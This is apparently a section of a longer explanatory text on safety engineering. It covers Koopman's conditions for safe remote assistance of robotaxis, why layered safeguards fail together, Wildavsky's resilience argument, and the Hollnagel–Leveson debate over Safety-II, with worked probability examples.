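Robotaxi companies use remote assistants as a general protection against situations the software has not learned. Human drivers also meet unfamiliar situations, but Koopman points out that they often sense something is wrong and slow down while they work out what to do. He thinks the safety of remote assistance depends on four conditions.

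The car has to detect when it needs to request help. Koopman considers this a hard and unsolved problem, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations unlike their training data. A car that wrongly classifies a scene as one it can handle will keep driving.

The assistant then has to understand the scene, and a live picture may not be enough. If someone is lying in the road, the assistant may need to know whether the car hit them or they tripped. A live picture also wouldn't show a "road closed" sign that the car might have passed a quarter of a mile back.

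A remote assistant needs enough time to help and the authority to do so. Koopman says understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds or longer. At 65 mph, a car travels about 580 metres in 20 seconds, so it has to be able to slow down or stop safely without advice. In the San Francisco power cut, questions arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Company policy may also forbid assistants to move a car remotely, even when they can see what is wrong.

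Finally, the assistant has to be right. If the assistant gives the car the wrong answer about whether a traffic light is red, the car has no better information to correct the mistake. Something similar happened in January 2026, when an assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. Koopman wants companies to train, qualify and monitor assistants for this reason.

All four conditions must hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the car asks in 90 per cent of the situations in which it needs help. When it does, the assistant understands the scene 95 per cent of the time, then has enough time and authority in 95 per cent of those cases, and finally gives the right answer in 98 per cent of the rest. The chance of success is

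0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.80

This protection therefore fails in one situation in five. Even perfect assistants with unlimited time would raise the success rate only to 90 per cent, because they can help only when the car requests it.

Koopman writes that every driverless-car incident in the news is, in a real sense, a failure of one of these conditions. This is of limited use in explaining incidents, since almost any mistake by a car counts as a failure to ask in time. The conditions are more useful before an accident, because a company can test each one separately.

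### Why layers fail together

Engineers often combine several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. This helps less when the safeguards tend to fail together.

Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which they have to work. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.001 per demand, and each safeguard fails for reasons of its own with a probability of 0.009. The result is

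P(both fail) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108

or about once in 900 demands, 11 times as often as the independent figure. The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of the failures of each safeguard, but for more than 90 per cent of the occasions on which both fail. A mechanic who repairs one safeguard at a time would see little sign of it.

Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness barely helps. All three would fail together once in a million demands if their failures were independent, but with the shared cause they would still do so about once in 1,000. The engineers would do better to keep two safeguards and reduce the shared part of their failures from a tenth to a hundredth. Both would then fail together about once in 5,000 demands.

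An unforeseen event is a likely cause of safeguards failing together, because engineers separate safeguards only against the dangers they think of. For example, they run two power cables along different routes because somebody thought of a fire. Whatever the safeguards still share is often something nobody saw as a danger. At the tank, the analysts knew that the shut-off and the operator relied on the same gauge, but they didn't realise that a change of liquid would give both a false reading without breaking anything.

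Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that became stranded when a concert, held away from the street where they stopped, overloaded the mobile phone network. Staff can deal with one car losing its connection, but the concert cut off many cars at once. Koopman and Widen ask what an earthquake would do to both the network and the traffic lights.

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a part. Suppose conditions are unusual on one demand in 100, perhaps because of a flood, and each safeguard then fails half the time. If each fails once in 100 demands overall, it fails about once in 200 under ordinary conditions. Even if the two fail independently under any given conditions, both fail about once in 400 demands, almost always when conditions are unusual. Multiplying the failure rates from tests under ordinary conditions would give about once in 39,000.

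Using different kinds of equipment reduces this problem. At Fukushima, an air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived the tsunami and supplied power to cool reactors 5 and 6. But different machines can still fail from a shared cause. For example, people may neglect one safeguard because they are relying on another, as Sagan warned about guards.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished *anticipation*, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from *resilience*, which is the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and learn from them. Banning a risky drug is an example of anticipation. An industry that can quickly develop new drugs provides resilience because it can respond to diseases that nobody has seen yet.

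Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, summarises his reasoning in *Risks in the Modern World*. He argued that many serious risks, perhaps most, are surprises, so society should become better able to withstand them, partly by becoming richer. In his view, money spent on preventing a danger that never comes can't be used against one that does. But he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

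The tank's figures show when this argument works. The three scenarios the analysts listed account for €7,500 of the true annual risk of €17,500, so preventing them perfectly would save €7,500 a year. A wall that halved the damage from every spill would save €8,750, even if its builders knew nothing about the lighter solvent. But if the analysts found that scenario too, perfect prevention would save the full €17,500. Prevention therefore saves more when it removes a larger share of the total risk than the share of the damage that general protection avoids. Resilience looks best when the list misses much of the risk and most of the damage is recoverable.

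The wall also shows that the two strategies overlap. Its owners have to build it before a spill, as with anticipation, but they don't have to predict the cause. Under FLEX, plants also prepare equipment in advance for an event that nobody has specified. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, Wildavsky's distinction is commonplace in risk management, where professionals use other names for it.

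Ale and colleagues object that learning from errors requires an error to happen first, and that error may be fatal. In their example, society can rebuild a highway bridge that collapses, so in one sense it is resilient to bridge collapses, but that doesn't make a bridge with a significant chance of collapsing safe enough. It also matters who recovers, since a chemical company may survive an explosion that kills the welder next to the tank.

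They also worry that if everyone expects people to cope with problems as they arise, a company may save money by having its engineers do less analysis. Some dangers that the analysis would have found then become surprises, which can seem to confirm that dangers are unpredictable.

### Hollnagel's Safety-II

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) makes a related argument about people at work. It describes two ways to think about safety. The aim of *Safety-I* is for as few things as possible to go wrong. People look for the causes of failures and remove them, and tend to see workers as a source of error. In *Safety-II*, people try to make as many things as possible go right, and they see workers as a resource because workers adjust to conditions that written procedures did not anticipate.

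Safety departments mostly study failures, even when a task succeeds 9,999 times out of 10,000. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. For example, a nurse's time-saving shortcut usually helps the ward run smoothly, but it may cause harm when it coincides with a colleague's shortcut. To understand the failure, managers first have to know how people normally do the work, which may differ from how the managers imagine it.

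The Therac-25 accidents support this. Operators had a habit of continuing after a malfunction, and anyone who watched a few ordinary, successful treatments could have noticed it before it contributed to an overdose.

Hollnagel and colleagues also advise managers to choose which events to study by frequency rather than severity, since many small improvements may add up to more than one large one. This advice is doubtful when severity is heavy-tailed. The fire insurer, for example, prevented the frequent smaller claims without reducing its risk of bankruptcy.

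### Leveson's objection and the replies

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Hollnagel's account of existing practice a straw man. She writes that in 40 years she never met an engineer who believed that people could foresee and prevent everything. She also rejects the idea that working proactively is new, because engineers in aerospace and defence have analysed hazards before accidents for about 70 years. She considers Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it takes resources away from methods that work.

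Leveson's main disagreement is about design. She argues that workers can handle the unexpected only if the system lets them find out that something is wrong, gives them accurate information about its state while there is still time, and provides some means of intervening. At Fukushima, she says, the operators were highly trained, but the flood had left them without their instruments and controls. She mistakenly describes them as unable to shut down the nuclear reaction. The reactors had shut down automatically after the earthquake, and the operators lost cooling instead, which supports her point equally well.

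These requirements closely resemble Koopman's conditions for remote assistants. In both cases, engineers have to provide the information, time and controls in advance, so human adaptability can't replace design.

Leveson also doubts that people learn much from success. In one hospital, a new kind of operation required a nurse to give a drug beforehand, which similar operations had never required. Nobody told her about the change, and the doctor and nurse each thought someone else was responsible. Her past experience had taught her that leaving out the drug was safe. The hospital investigated with Leveson's methods only after this had happened three times.

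She adds that more things going right does not necessarily mean fewer going wrong. For example, a chemical plant can meet its production target every day while polluting a river. Citing the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, she argues that people under pressure to be efficient move towards the limits of safe behaviour, and often discover those limits only by crossing them.

Ale and colleagues give a similar warning, using the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife. Diverting aircraft to a small airport and taking off in poor visibility were both routine and could be seen as intelligent coping, but they combined with other ordinary adjustments to cause the disaster.

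Hollnagel and colleagues had partly answered Leveson in 2015, when they called the two approaches complementary and wrote that most harmful events are simple enough for the familiar methods. They wanted people to stay alert to failure as well as study success. Leveson finds this frustrating, because she thinks Hollnagel spends most of a book attacking established practices and then recommends keeping them. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, describes the contrast as one between centralised control and guided adaptability, in which safety staff help workers adapt.

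The two sides may also have different industries in mind. Hollnagel and colleagues write mainly about hospitals, and Leveson agrees that prevention is less systematic there than in aviation. Her defence of engineers is too generous if it extends to the organisations that employ them. AECL told a hospital that a Therac-25 overdose was impossible, which is hard to tell apart from believing it had foreseen everything.

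The blog post *safe by design* (Surfing Complexity, 2020) identifies a deeper difference between Leveson and supporters of resilience. It reads Leveson as saying that accidents ultimately come from design errors, because the design should have contained controls for the hazard. If so, better hazard analysis should prevent most accidents. Supporters of resilience doubt that designers of complex systems can ever foresee enough. Both sides argue mainly from principles and selected accidents, which can't show how often a better analysis would have prevented an accident. *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II and Safety III* (Aven, 2022) adds that the literature on all three approaches contains little about risk, although considering it would help people decide which approach suits a particular system.

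### When the first loss is final

Resilience is weakest when a single event can end the activity or kill the people it was supposed to protect. Ale and colleagues point out that relying on resilience means assuming the system will never stray so far from safe operation that it cannot recover. Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would destroy it. Its chance of being destroyed within 50 years is about 39 per cent. Faster recovery from smaller accidents would not change this figure, but halving the yearly probability would reduce it to 22 per cent.

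Listing and preventing scenarios is weak protection against a loss that has never happened, because it makes only the listed scenarios less likely and there are no accident records to help complete the list.

That leaves precautions that work the first time, whatever the cause, such as keeping less dangerous material or avoiding conditions in which a very large loss is possible. Ale and colleagues consider precaution probably the most expensive strategy, because its costs include all the benefits people give up. Its value is also hard to prove, since nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen. A company that removes its solvent tank may lose money every year even though the tank would never have exploded.

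A limit on the possible harm is reliable only if the knowledge behind it is sound, as the designers of Castle Bravo found. A limit on the amount of solvent in the yard is more dependable because the effects of solvent are better understood and anyone can measure how much is there.
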